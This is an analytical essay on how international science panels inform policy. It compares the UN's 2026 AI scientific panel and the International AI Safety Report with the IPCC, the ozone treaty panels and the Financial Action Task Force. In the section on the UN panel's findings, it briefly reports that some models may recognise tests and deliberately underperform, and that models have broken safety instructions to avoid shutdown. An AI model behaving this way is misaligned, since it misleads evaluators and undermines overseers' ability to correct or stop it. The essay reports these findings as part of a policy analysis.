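The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, after a vote in which the United States objected. Their terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to Minkara, who writes for the UN's information centre in Washington. The members are 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States.

At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Ressa is a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, but gives neither final say over the text. It also lets the panel form working groups and consult outside experts informally.

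### Staff, money and disagreement

The UN's digital technology office, under Amandeep Singh Gill, runs the panel's secretariat with help from the ITU and UNESCO. The UN says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that no UN body reviews or approves the findings. But UN employees did work on the text. Three people from the United Nations University helped edit and draft it, taking their instructions on content from the panel, and nine officials from other parts of the UN served as rapporteurs.

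The General Assembly gave the panel no new budget. It asked the secretary-general to manage within existing resources and invited donations, which the UN has to make public. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation, contributed. The secretariat acknowledges that the panel could not have done its job without these donors. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) notes that rich countries and a few foundations pay for many bodies meant to serve the developing world. The panel could also run short of money if a few donors lose interest.

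It is harder to find out how the members settle their differences. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that when the Assembly appointed them, one speaker urged them to agree on and publish a procedure for this. He thought governments would use the reports widely only if they trusted the panel's independence and rigour.

The panel describes its first report as a "broad consensus" and says that no member has to endorse every point. The members affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning that they were not unanimous. Their account of the process gives the number of meetings but does not explain how they resolved disagreements. The report often sets out both sides when researchers outside the panel disagree, but readers cannot tell what the 40 members disagreed about among themselves or whose views prevailed.

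### What the panel found

The members had about three months to write. They met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The UN had promised a first annual report for July 2026, and the document published on 1 July was the panel's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). It has 58 pages, including the references. The panel does not rate its confidence in each finding, so readers have to judge how certain a finding is from the wording and the evidence.

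The panel makes its firmest claims about how fast AI is improving. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for general-purpose models, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026.

The panel is just as firm that testing and governance have fallen behind. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Models may have memorised the answers to published tests, and some may recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it. The panel counts more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary codes, but finds that those who use them rarely measure whether they work.

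The panel also states its figures on concentration without much hedging. In 2025 the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15 per cent. Private firms produced 91 per cent of that year's notable models. The panel argues that poorer countries need more than access to these models, because a country that cannot test or adapt a system has little control over how it works. In one example involving Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

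The panel considers AI's benefits real but dependent on how people use it. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The screening prevented blindness because an existing network of clinics could treat the patients it identified. In a Turkish experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in maths practice than those without AI, but later underperformed when tested on what they had learned. A tutoring version that gave hints reduced this problem.

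The panel says that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking, and that models have broken safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid shutdown. It is more cautious about the consequences, saying that the gap between AI's abilities and the means of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" without estimating how likely that is.

Its most tentative findings concern the economy. Employment among young American workers in jobs exposed to AI fell by about 15 per cent in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel concludes that research cannot yet establish how AI will affect labour markets. Growth forecasts vary even more, from one estimate that productivity will rise by less than 1 per cent over ten years to a scenario of full automation in which output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply.

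The panel also says it cannot tell with confidence how large a danger AI poses through biological and chemical weapons, although studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make bioengineered agents.

#### Where the wording is too strong

The executive summary sometimes makes stronger claims than the evidence supports. It says that sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, has been linked to "documented deaths". The evidence in the detailed sections is largely lawsuits and testimony to the US Congress, which allege a link but do not prove one. This matters because many officials will read only the summary.

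The summary also says that more than 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The section on the economy gives roughly 60 per cent, for the United States only, and compares 2018 with 1940. The mistake does not affect any major conclusion, but another round of review would probably have caught it.

The panel did not always keep to its non-prescriptive mandate either. It says that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and that agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) "demands action". It also calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. The members may well be right, but a government that wants the UN to have less influence over AI could see this as a UN body arguing for a larger UN role.

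### The Global Dialogue and plans for 2027

The panel presents its report each year at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which lasts up to two days and is also open to companies, researchers and civil society. Participants can discuss the findings but cannot approve or amend them. The president of the General Assembly appoints the meeting's two co-chairs, who write a summary. The panel's co-chairs also answer directly to the Assembly in up to two sessions a year, where governments can give their views.

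The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026), with briefs on particular topics before then. The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, Fudan University reports. Its co-chairs must also consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact at the Assembly's 82nd session.

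The Assembly may also use that review to decide whether the panel continues and on what terms. Governments cannot edit the comprehensive report, but they could change or end the panel's mandate soon after reading it, well before the members' terms expire. Members who want the panel to survive therefore have a reason to avoid offending too many governments, even though nobody can give them orders.

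### How the two processes compare

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the mandate | Bletchley summit and British rules | General Assembly resolution |
| Who picks the authors | The chair | The secretary-general proposes, the General Assembly appoints |
| Who may change the text | The chair, after comments from nominated experts | The 40 members |
| Disagreement | Footnotes or an appendix | A general statement that members need not endorse every point |
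| Scope | Risks of advanced general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Length | A comprehensive review within its scope | A yearly summary; the first has 58 pages |
| Speed | Interim version six months after the summit, full report after 14 | Preliminary report ten months after the resolution |

Governments have more influence over who writes the UN report than over who writes the International AI Safety Report, but they have less influence over the UN report's drafts. They cannot block a sentence in either report, although they can do so when they approve climate summaries line by line.

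The difference in speed comes mostly from politics. UN member states took about 17 months to go from agreeing in principle to appointing the panel's members. The members then finished their report less than four months after their first meeting. Bengio's team started almost immediately because one government had written the rules and one person could choose the writers.

### The case for two separate reports

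Pouget and colleagues had already argued in August 2024 that no single process could be inclusive, fast and scientifically rigorous at the same time. Their paper followed a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative. At the time, the first International AI Safety Report was unfinished and the UN panel was only a proposal.

Scope is part of the problem. A report on the dangers of the most advanced models suits governments that worry about those dangers. Many others, including France and China, also want to build their own AI industries and may care more about missing the benefits. A report that covers everything gives them a reason to take part, but it takes longer to write and contains more to argue about. Countries such as Britain and the United States might then complain that it covered risk too thinly.

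Writers face another conflict when they choose evidence. Official scientific reports traditionally rely on peer-reviewed papers and government data, but much important AI research appears outside journals, and companies hold many of the latest results. Waiting for peer review will make a report out of date, but without it the writers must check each source themselves and deal with companies that choose what to share.

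The last conflict is between independence and political support. Officials who help write a report are more likely to accept it, and the contacts they make can help in later negotiations. But their involvement slows the work and can weaken the findings, especially on uncertain questions such as how likely a future disaster is.

Pouget and colleagues therefore wanted two reports. The UN would produce a broad one over several years, and governments would help write it. Independent scientists would publish the other every year, covering only the risks of advanced AI. This second report would have a permanent host and secure funding. Pouget and colleagues found a weakness in each of the three hosts they considered. The network of AI safety institutes had too few countries, the OECD had trouble including China as an equal, and the International Science Council, which brings together scientific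 organisations, had less reliable funding.

They also wanted the two groups to share some experts and hold joint events, but to stay separate enough that a political dispute at the UN could not delay the scientists. They advised against a purely scientific report from the UN because they thought it might dilute the material on AI risks without gaining the political support that comes from involving governments.

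### A proposal to let governments vote on the text

In April 2025, while member states were still negotiating, Morse, Trager and Lall proposed a way for one body to have both scientific independence and political support (*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, 2025). The draft at that point had a committee of 20 experts and an advisory committee of 40 people serving in a personal capacity. Morse and colleagues wanted to replace the advisory committee with a council of 40 governments, which the General Assembly would elect for three years.

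Under their plan, 15 to 20 experts without current ties to governments or industry would write the annual report. Four working groups would supply material for it, covering capabilities and risks, effects on society, access, and sustainable development. Each group would have another 15 to 20 specialists, including up to three with links to industry, and would publish twice a year. The British institute could help lead the capabilities and risks group and bring the UN its experience from the International AI Safety Report.

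The council would then vote on the experts' text. Any government could add a dissenting footnote, but changing a sentence would require a two-thirds majority. Approving the whole report would require the same majority if the council could not reach consensus. The International Atomic Energy Agency and the General Assembly already use this majority for important decisions.

If all 40 governments voted, 27 would have to support a change, so no country could weaken a finding alone, but a large group could. For example, the UN panel's report cites a study which found that language models rate countries with tighter media control more favourably. Many governments might prefer to leave that out, and under this plan they could remove it if enough others voted with them.

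The vote on the whole report is riskier. If 14 governments refused to approve it, the rest would fall short of two-thirds, and Morse and colleagues do not explain what would happen then. They could fix this by letting the experts publish their version anyway, with the council's objections attached.

### How the arguments hold up

The General Assembly dropped the separate advisory committee and created one panel of 40 experts whose text no government can change. This arrangement differs from both plans and is close to the scientist-led UN report that Pouget and colleagues advised against.

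They were partly right to fear dilution. The panel does warn of catastrophic harm, and Bengio stressed it at the launch. But its short report covers seven subject areas. Security and loss of control share one of these with AI's environmental effects, and the panel gives each only a few paragraphs. A government that wanted to know how to test a model for dangerous abilities would find problems and possible responses listed in little detail.

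The UN panel's first report fits the claim that a process has to give something up, although people from 37 countries wrote it in a few months and it covered a very broad subject. Pouget and colleagues were mainly concerned with including governments, and the panel was fast partly because governments had no role in the drafting. The panel also postponed its comprehensive report, and the mistakes in the summary suggest that the members were short of time. One hurried report cannot prove the claim, and the 2027 edition, which the members have about a year to write, will be a better test.

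The International AI Safety Report has followed the plan more closely. Its second full edition appeared about a year after the first, so a yearly report by independent scientists is feasible. But its international representation is still limited. Only about 30 governments, most of them from rich countries, had a nominee on the original advisory panel.

There are now two reports, as Pouget and colleagues wanted, but independent experts write both. Pouget and colleagues wanted the UN to bring officials and scientists together to work through the findings, and nobody has taken on that role. The Global Dialogue comes too late for that, since governments meet there only after the panel has finished writing.

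This also means that the central idea of Morse and colleagues, that governments would take the findings more seriously after voting on them, remains untested, although a council meeting three times a year might have fitted into the panel's schedule. They were more clearly right about the workload. They doubted that a small committee could run the working groups and write every report within a year, and the UN panel's 40 members finished only a preliminary report by their first deadline.

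Bengio leads one group and co-leads the other, which provides some of the coordination that Pouget and colleagues recommended. He can tell each group what the other is working on and help them avoid duplication. But his two roles also make agreement between the reports somewhat less convincing than it would be if the groups had separate leaders.

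## How does the IPCC turn science into text that governments accept?

The summary for policymakers is the short version of each Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) report and the part that most people read. Government delegates must agree on every line of the summary before the IPCC publishes it, a power that governments do not have over either AI report.

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. It has 195 member countries and does no research of its own, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 26 July* (2021). Its authors assess published studies in three working groups, which cover the physical science, the effects of climate change and how to adapt to them, and ways to cut emissions. Each group's report has more than 1,000 pages and a summary of about 30 pages.

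Governments worked out the approval procedure by trial and error. *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) describes how the 1990 session on the first report's overall conclusions ended at four in the morning, a day late, with delegates shouting at one another on the podium. Lobbyists for fossil fuel companies and environmental groups could suggest wording then, but at a 1995 session on the second report, the chair asked observers to leave the floor to governments. By that time, the rules required governments to approve the text line by line.

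### One assessment cycle

Governments shape an IPCC report before anyone writes it. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), experts draft an outline at a scoping meeting. Governments help nominate these experts, and the bureau, a group of climate specialists whom governments elect to run each cycle, chooses from the nominees. The member governments then decide whether the report will go ahead and set its scope, timetable and budget.

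Some governments use the outline stage to keep subjects out of IPCC reports. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval*, based partly on observing IPCC meetings between 2014 and 2022, mentions oil-producing countries that opposed the term "fossil fuel" in outlines.

For the sixth assessment, governments elected the bureau in October 2015 and approved the outline of the physical science report in September 2017. The IPCC called for authors within a week. Governments and observer organisations such as research bodies nominate authors, but the bureau selects them and can add names of its own. It has to look for a range of scientific views, regions and experience. The IPCC lists 234 experts from 64 countries for this report, 41 per cent of them from developing countries and economies in transition. Most had never worked on an IPCC report, and all were volunteers.

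IPCC authors rely mainly on peer-reviewed research, though they can use other material if they justify it. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second. Governments then comment on the final draft of the summary. According to an IPCC infographic, the physical science report received 23,462, 51,387 and 3,158 comments in these three rounds, from 1,891 experts and 47 governments. Review editors, who do not write the chapters they oversee, check that the authors have considered every substantive comment. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so anyone can trace how a chapter changed.

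IPCC authors must also use fixed terms to state how sure they are. They rate their confidence in a finding from very low to very high, depending on how strong the evidence is and how far researchers agree. Where they can estimate a probability, they use a separate scale from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". Governments pay close attention to these words. In 2007, China and Saudi Arabia tried to weaken the finding that human greenhouse gas emissions had "very likely" caused most of the observed warming, partly by proposing to delete "very", which would have lowered the stated probability.

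The physical science report took almost four years from outline to approval, and the whole sixth assessment lasted from 2015 to 2023. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas* counts 782 authors, 66,000 peer-reviewed articles and almost 200,000 review comments for an assessment.

### The approval session

Governments approve the summary line by line, but they only "accept" the chapters behind it. Acceptance means they consider the chapters comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not agreed on the wording, and the cover must describe the report as "not approved in detail". After acceptance, the IPCC (2024) allows only minor edits and changes that keep the chapters consistent with the summary. Authors must list those changes in writing. A government that wins an argument over the summary may therefore cause a small correction in a chapter,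 but it cannot rewrite the chapter's findings.

A session normally lasts about a week. The text appears on a screen, and the authors sit on the podium beside the chair. Delegates who dislike a sentence are expected to suggest another, and the authors judge whether the new version still fits the research.

If only a few countries object to a sentence, they may meet the authors in a "huddle" at the back of the room. The chair sends larger disputes to a contact group, a separate meeting led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. The sentence then returns to the full session and passes when nobody asks to speak against it.

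One persistent government can hold up a sentence, but the rules allow the IPCC to record a dissenting view, and few governments want to appear alone. Hughes reports that Saudi Arabia dropped an objection at the 1995 session in Madrid when it faced being the only country named in a footnote. Authors also have some leverage. In 2014, governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice and became more cooperative only when the authors threatened to resign.

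Every government has the same right to object, but some are much better able to use it. Hughes counted the recorded interventions at the three working group sessions of the sixth assessment and found that the EU and its member states, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59 per cent of them. Of 177 countries that attended at least one of five sessions on the IPCC's overall reports, 104 sent a single delegate. One person cannot follow the main session and a contact group at the same time, so these countries can miss the meeting where others settle the wording.

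### A sentence in Berlin

In April 2014, delegates from 107 countries met in Berlin to approve the fifth assessment's summary on cutting emissions. The draft stated that 80 per cent of the growth in greenhouse gas emissions between 2000 and 2010 had come from burning fossil fuels. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) records what happened to this sentence.

Saudi Arabia, supported by Venezuela, Egypt, Qatar, Iraq and others, wanted the sentence to cover 1970 to 2010. It also proposed removing the words "fossil fuels", and argued that fossil fuels' share would be lower over four decades. Germany, Britain, Sweden, Jamaica and Mexico wanted to keep the draft. Belgium said "we are here to make a summary for, not by, policymakers". An author confirmed that the assessment was meant to focus on the latest decade. Rajendra Pachauri, who chaired the IPCC, warned that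 the press would report that a few countries had got the statement removed.

A smaller group then agreed on a new version. It attributes about 78 per cent of the increase from 1970 to 2010 to fossil fuels and industrial processes, and gives a similar share for 2000 to 2010. This version used the longer period Saudi Arabia wanted and moved the recent decade to the end of the sentence. But it kept the words "fossil fuel", and its figure for the four decades was almost as high as the one in the draft, although it now included industrial processes.

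Delegates rewrote several other sentences in the same part of the summary:

| Subject | Draft | Approved version |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in emissions | Faster in 2000–2010 than in each of the previous three decades | Continued from 1970 to 2010, with larger increases per decade towards the end |
| All carbon dioxide emitted from 1750 to 2010 | More than half, about 1,100 of 2,000 billion tonnes, came in the last 40 years | About half came in the last 40 years |
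| Sources of the growth from 2000 to 2010 | About 75 per cent from energy supply and industry | Energy supply 47 per cent, industry 30, transport 11, buildings 3 |

The first two sentences became vaguer and the third became more detailed. Despite the vaguer wording on growth, readers could still see the acceleration, because delegates also approved a sentence that gave growth rates.

#### What governments deleted

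Delegates went much further with a set of graphs that grouped countries by income. The authors explained that, of the indicators they had assessed, income had the most important influence on emissions, and that other groupings would hide how little the poorest countries emit. Opponents pointed out that the categories came from the World Bank, and feared that negotiators would use them in the talks on a new climate agreement. After three days without a deal, delegates deleted every graph that used the income groups from that part of the summary, along with one that grouped countries by region.

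The section on international cooperation did little better. Robert Stavins, the Harvard economist who had helped lead the work on it, protested in a letter to the working group's chairs, which he published. In *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?*, Stavins (2014) reports that a contact group of governments removed almost 75 per cent of the text in about two hours, late at night. Many of its members were climate negotiators, so he thought they had an "irreconcilable conflict of interest" when they judged research on their own agreements. He stressed that the approval process had not changed the chapters or the longer technical summary.

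The chairs called his questions "relevant and important" in their reply, IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (2014). PIK's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014) reports that one of the chairs and several leading authors then discussed the deleted material in the journal *Science*.

The most serious cuts in Berlin therefore concerned how to classify countries and how well their agreements work. Under the same procedure, governments might readily approve an AI panel's description of how models fail a test but resist its comparison of national AI laws.

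#### When governments strengthen a finding

Approval can also make a summary firmer. The draft of the 2021 summary on physical science said that "human influence has warmed the climate system". Luxembourg, supported by France, Britain, Jamaica and others, wanted the sentence to call the human cause unequivocal. China, India and Saudi Arabia opposed the change.

The authors then proposed calling it "unequivocal" that human influence had warmed the climate system. After further discussion, a compromise said that human influence had "unequivocally warmed the atmosphere, ocean, and land", the parts of the system for which the human cause was certain. Saudi Arabia still objected to "unequivocally". The session's co-chair, Valérie Masson-Delmotte, replied that this was a statement of fact, and Saudi Arabia accepted the sentence after a small edit. Governments accepted the stronger wording because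 the authors could defend it from the research, though in Berlin the authors' support had not been enough to save the graphs.

### Influence on treaties and targets

Governments were already considering a climate treaty when they founded the IPCC. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) quotes the panel's original mandate, in which governments asked for "elements for inclusion in a possible future international convention on climate". The IPCC published its first report in 1990, and governments agreed on the UN's climate convention in 1992. The report probably helped them reach agreement by giving negotiators a common account of the problem, but their earlier interest in a treaty means the IPCC was not the only cause.

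Governments and the IPCC also influenced each other in later cases. In the Kyoto Protocol, governments agreed to controversial rules on the carbon that forests and soils absorb, and then asked the IPCC to assess the science. The IPCC's 2000 report gave them a scientific basis and methods for applying those rules.

In 2007, an IPCC report included a table of possible emission cuts for rich and poor countries. The table shaped discussion at that year's climate conference in Bali, but governments eventually rejected its approach.

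The 2018 report on 1.5 °C also began with politics. Caribbean countries had argued for years that 2 °C of warming threatened their survival. The 2015 Paris climate conference adopted 1.5 °C as a goal and invited the IPCC to study it. According to Hughes, few scientists had worked on 1.5 °C before then, and the report helped make it a normal target for research and negotiation. The report concluded that the goal was still possible but would require "unprecedented" changes in all aspects of society.

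A country reaches net zero when it removes as much greenhouse gas as it emits. By 2021, officials spoke of net-zero targets as promises countries had already made. At the opening of that year's approval session, the deputy head of the UN Environment Programme asked governments to turn their net-zero commitments into action. The head of the climate convention's secretariat urged them to plan for a 45 per cent cut in emissions by 2030 and net zero by 2050.

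The timing suggests that the 2018 report affected what governments were willing to promise, but does not prove it. Governments had set the temperature goal before the report existed and might have adopted such targets anyway. A national target would count as uptake only if a record showed that officials adopted it because of the report.

### Influence on emissions

Emissions grew faster from 2000 to 2010 than in the previous three decades, averaging 2.2 per cent a year compared with 1.3 per cent, even though governments had introduced more and more climate policies. By 2010 the IPCC had published four full assessments, and the climate convention was 18 years old.

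Those figures end too early to judge the 1.5 °C report. But in 2021, three years after it appeared, the head of the convention's secretariat said the world was heading for more than 3 °C of warming.

The IPCC may still have slowed the growth of emissions, but nobody can observe how fast they would have grown without it. It also has no say over power stations or fuel taxes. Its influence on what governments discuss and sign is much easier to see than its influence on emissions, and an AI panel should expect the same gap. Such a panel might persuade governments to put model testing on a summit agenda, or even into a treaty, without making any particular company's models safer.

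### Slowness, caution and dilution

An IPCC assessment cycle is meant to take five to seven years, but the sixth took longer. Michael Oppenheimer, a Princeton professor who has worked on several IPCC reports, estimates that only 5 to 10 per cent of the science in each new assessment is new, according to an article on the Rainforest Journalism Fund site. He would like the IPCC to write full assessments less often and produce more short reports on questions that policymakers need answered. Governments agreed to one such short report, on 1.5 °C of warming, in April 2016 and approved it in October 2018. That was faster than a full assessment but still slow compared with the pace of AI development.

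The IPCC's long review still misses some mistakes. The 2007 assessment wrongly predicted that the Himalayas would lose all their glaciers within 25 years, as *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* recounts. After public criticism, the UN secretary-general and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, for an independent review. The IPCC then adopted a procedure for correcting errors and a policy on conflicts of interest.

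Critics also find the summaries too cautious. Governments add qualifications that make sentences safer but harder to use. During the 2022 session on cutting emissions, Saudi Arabia tried at least seven times to insert "unabated", so that sentences about reducing emissions would apply only to fuels burned without capturing the carbon. The summary grew from 31 to 53 pages during that session, and Hughes suspects some governments wanted to make its message harder to spread.

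Authors may also soften a draft in advance because they know which sentences will cause trouble. De Pryck calls this self-censorship, but notes that authors sometimes fight for a passage. In 2013 they kept one on the total amount of carbon dioxide humanity can emit for a given level of warming, although they knew from earlier comments that some governments disliked the idea. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed it at the session, according to *Changing climate change*, and it was among the last things delegates approved.

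#### Does approval bind governments?

Defenders of the procedure reply that governments cannot easily disown a text they have approved. Pachauri told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had "full ownership" of the latest assessment because all of them had approved it. De Pryck considers approval one of the main reasons for the IPCC's high legitimacy among policymakers. As a side effect of approval, campaigners now use the summaries as evidence when they sue governments or companies.

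The conduct of governments supports part of this argument, since they would have had little reason to spend three days fighting over graphs in Berlin if they had expected everyone to ignore the result. But the same fear of being held to a text also leads them to delete it. Stavins wrote in Resources' *Understanding the IPCC* that governments had cut his section because it conflicted with their negotiating positions, not because they doubted the science. A summary may therefore bind governments mainly on findings that pose little threat to those positions.

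The United States approved the 1.5 °C report in 2018 but had a statement added to the record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. Two months later, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia refused to let the UN climate conference "welcome" the report. Other governments could still quote the approved text against them but could not make them act on it.

Several researchers would keep the procedure but rely on it less. They want the IPCC to publicize the chapters and technical summaries more, since governments do not edit these line by line. Some also suggest moving the most contested political questions to a separate group outside government control. Pouget and colleagues proposed a similar division for AI.

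### Copies of the procedure

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), often described as the IPCC for nature, also asks governments to approve its summaries. De Pryck explains that IPBES and the UN Environment Programme's *Global Environment Outlook* adopted this arrangement because the IPCC seemed so successful. Researchers who have studied IPBES sessions describe similar negotiations over wording.

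De Pryck gives no evidence that IPBES gained the IPCC's influence when it adopted the IPCC's procedure, and the procedure alone may not be enough. Hughes finds that delegates fight over IPCC summaries mainly because they expect the same sentences to come up again in the climate talks. If no important negotiation depends on a body's summary, few governments may bother to contest it, even if the body copies every step of the IPCC's approval process. This could happen with AI, which so far has no equivalent of the climate convention.

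Bommasani, an AI policy researcher at Stanford, would borrow different parts of the IPCC, such as its open nominations and standard wording for uncertainty. He wants NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, to use them to build agreement among scientists on AI policy. A conference could start sooner than a body of 195 governments and would have no delegates to delete its findings. But governments would not have approved those findings, and could treat them as the opinion of a profession with close ties to the AI industry.

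## How did the ozone panels and the Financial Action Task Force change national rules?

The *Montreal Protocol* (1987) is a treaty that limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Its expert panels only advise, as the IPCC does, but the treaty requires governments to review their limits regularly and gives them a quick way to tighten them. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which is not based on a treaty, gets governments to change their laws by grading countries and publishing the names of those that fall short.

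### From ozone assessment to binding limit

Article 6 of the treaty, reprinted in UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, requires governments to assess their controls "at least every four years", starting in 1990. They must convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment, and the panels have a year to report. A government that dislikes the findings can argue about how to respond, but it cannot prevent the issue from being discussed.

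Atmospheric scientists on the Scientific Assessment Panel estimate how much ozone has been lost and how much more would be lost under different limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. A separate panel studies what the extra ultraviolet radiation does to people, crops and wildlife. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel works out what could replace each chemical, how soon and at what cost. The treaty thus gives the atmospheric and industrial questions to different people. A refrigerator maker may be right that no new coolant will be ready for five years, but that doesn't change how much chlorine the atmosphere can take.

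The technology panel does much of its work in committees on particular uses of ozone-depleting chemicals, such as refrigeration, foams and firefighting. Engineers from companies that make or use the chemicals sit on these committees as individuals and declare their interests. Governments wanted these engineers because companies held most of the practical knowledge. In the 1980s, for example, electronics manufacturers cleaned circuit boards with a solvent called CFC-113, and their engineers were best able to test whether water-based cleaning could replace it.

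Many of these engineers had limited reason to defend the old chemicals, because their employers bought CFCs and needed to know what to buy next. Some chemical companies also hoped to sell the replacements. Members with opposed commercial interests could challenge one another's claims. The engineers advised only on what was feasible, since governments set the limits.

Governments tighten a limit through what the treaty calls an adjustment. Members must receive the proposal six months before they meet. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing countries and the others. The new limit needs no ratification by national parliaments and binds every member, even those that voted against it, six months after the UN sends formal notice.

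Some national laws are written to follow these decisions. Since Congress amended it in 1990, the US Clean Air Act has required the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its schedule for phasing out a chemical when the treaty's members adopt a faster one.

Adjustments work only for chemicals that the treaty already covers. Adding a new one requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Governments needed one for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced many CFCs but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. The Ozone Secretariat's *Updated consolidation of the amendment proposals* (2016) compares four proposals that governments were still negotiating days before they agreed on an amendment in Kigali, Rwanda. The amendment took effect in 2019.

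#### How governments phased out CFC-12

CFC-12 was the coolant in most household refrigerators and car air conditioners. The 1987 treaty capped it and four other CFCs. Rich countries agreed to freeze consumption of the five at its 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from 1993 and 50 per cent from 1998.

The panels first reported in 1989. The scientists blamed the Antarctic ozone hole mainly on man-made chlorine and bromine compounds, and calculated that chlorine would keep rising under the 1987 limits. The technology experts found that industry could give up nearly all use of the five CFCs by 2000. In June 1990, governments meeting in London adopted an adjustment that set 2000 as the end date for rich countries.

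The scientists' next assessment, in 1991, found that ozone was also thinning over the middle latitudes, where most people in rich countries live, and in spring and summer as well as winter. Governments met again in Copenhagen in November 1992 and brought the end date forward to January 1996.

| Year | Limit under the 1987 treaty | After London, 1990 | After Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 80% of 1986 consumption | 80% | 25% |
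| 1996 | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| 1997 | 80% | 15% | 0 |
| 2000 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

A rich country that used 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12 in 1986 and none of the other four CFCs could have used 800 tonnes in 1996 under the original treaty and 500 under the London schedule. Under the Copenhagen schedule it could use none, apart from exempted essential uses such as asthma inhalers. Developing countries had until 2010 to phase out CFCs. World consumption of CFCs fell from roughly 1.1 million tonnes in 1986 to about 110,000 tonnes in 2001.

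The panels deserve only part of the credit. DuPont, the largest producer, had announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and governments meeting in Helsinki in May 1989 had already called for an end to them by 2000. The panels' influence is easiest to see in the changes to the phase-out dates, because they showed governments that 2000 was feasible and then gave them a reason to end CFCs sooner.

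#### Why ozone was an easier problem

Fewer than two dozen companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont made about a quarter. Regulators could therefore count the tonnes leaving a small number of factories. Replacements existed or were close to ready for most uses, so governments were asking consumers to buy a different refrigerator rather than go without one.

Rich countries also paid poorer ones to replace the chemicals. The treaty's Multilateral Fund, which governments agreed in London to set up, covers the extra cost and had provided more than $3 billion by 2014. Countries outside the treaty faced limits on trade in the controlled chemicals, so a developing country that stayed out would miss the funding and still have trouble buying CFCs. Without the fund and the trade rules, the scientific reports would probably have had much less effect.

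### How the Financial Action Task Force grades countries

The G7 governments, the European Commission and eight other countries founded FATF in 1989, according to *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026). Its first mandate lasted one year and covered profits from the drug trade. The members wrote forty recommendations, which they have since extended to terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. For example, governments should require banks to identify their customers and check risky ones more closely.

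FATF's recommendations are not legally binding. FATF has only about 40 members, but nearly every other country belongs to one of nine regional bodies that have promised to apply the recommendations. Most of these countries had no part in writing them.

In a mutual evaluation, experts from other countries and international organisations check a country against a handbook of nearly 200 pages. They review the country's laws, visit it, and write a draft report that it can dispute. FATF's members discuss the final version before publishing it. The evaluators rate the country on each recommendation, from "compliant" to "non-compliant", and separately judge how well its system works in practice. Each country goes through this about once every ten years.

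A country with too many failing ratings can be put on a public list, but it first gets time to improve. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2025) describes countries on the "grey list" as "actively working with the FATF" to fix serious weaknesses. The "black list" is for the worst cases. *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* asks all countries to apply extra checks to business with blacklisted countries and, in the most serious cases, to take countermeasures, which only Iran and North Korea have faced.

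FATF's early members explicitly rejected blacklists and relied on peer pressure. FATF first named countries publicly in 2000 and adopted its present system in 2010.

### Does listing speed up legislation?

In 2001 fewer than ten countries had made terrorist financing a crime. About 20 had a strong law against it by 2009, and more than 100 had one by 2015. Julia Morse, a political scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, compared how quickly listed and unlisted countries adopted such laws after FATF began its current lists. After five years, almost all the listed countries had a strong law, compared with about a quarter of the unlisted ones. She estimates that listed countries were eight times as likely to adopt one.

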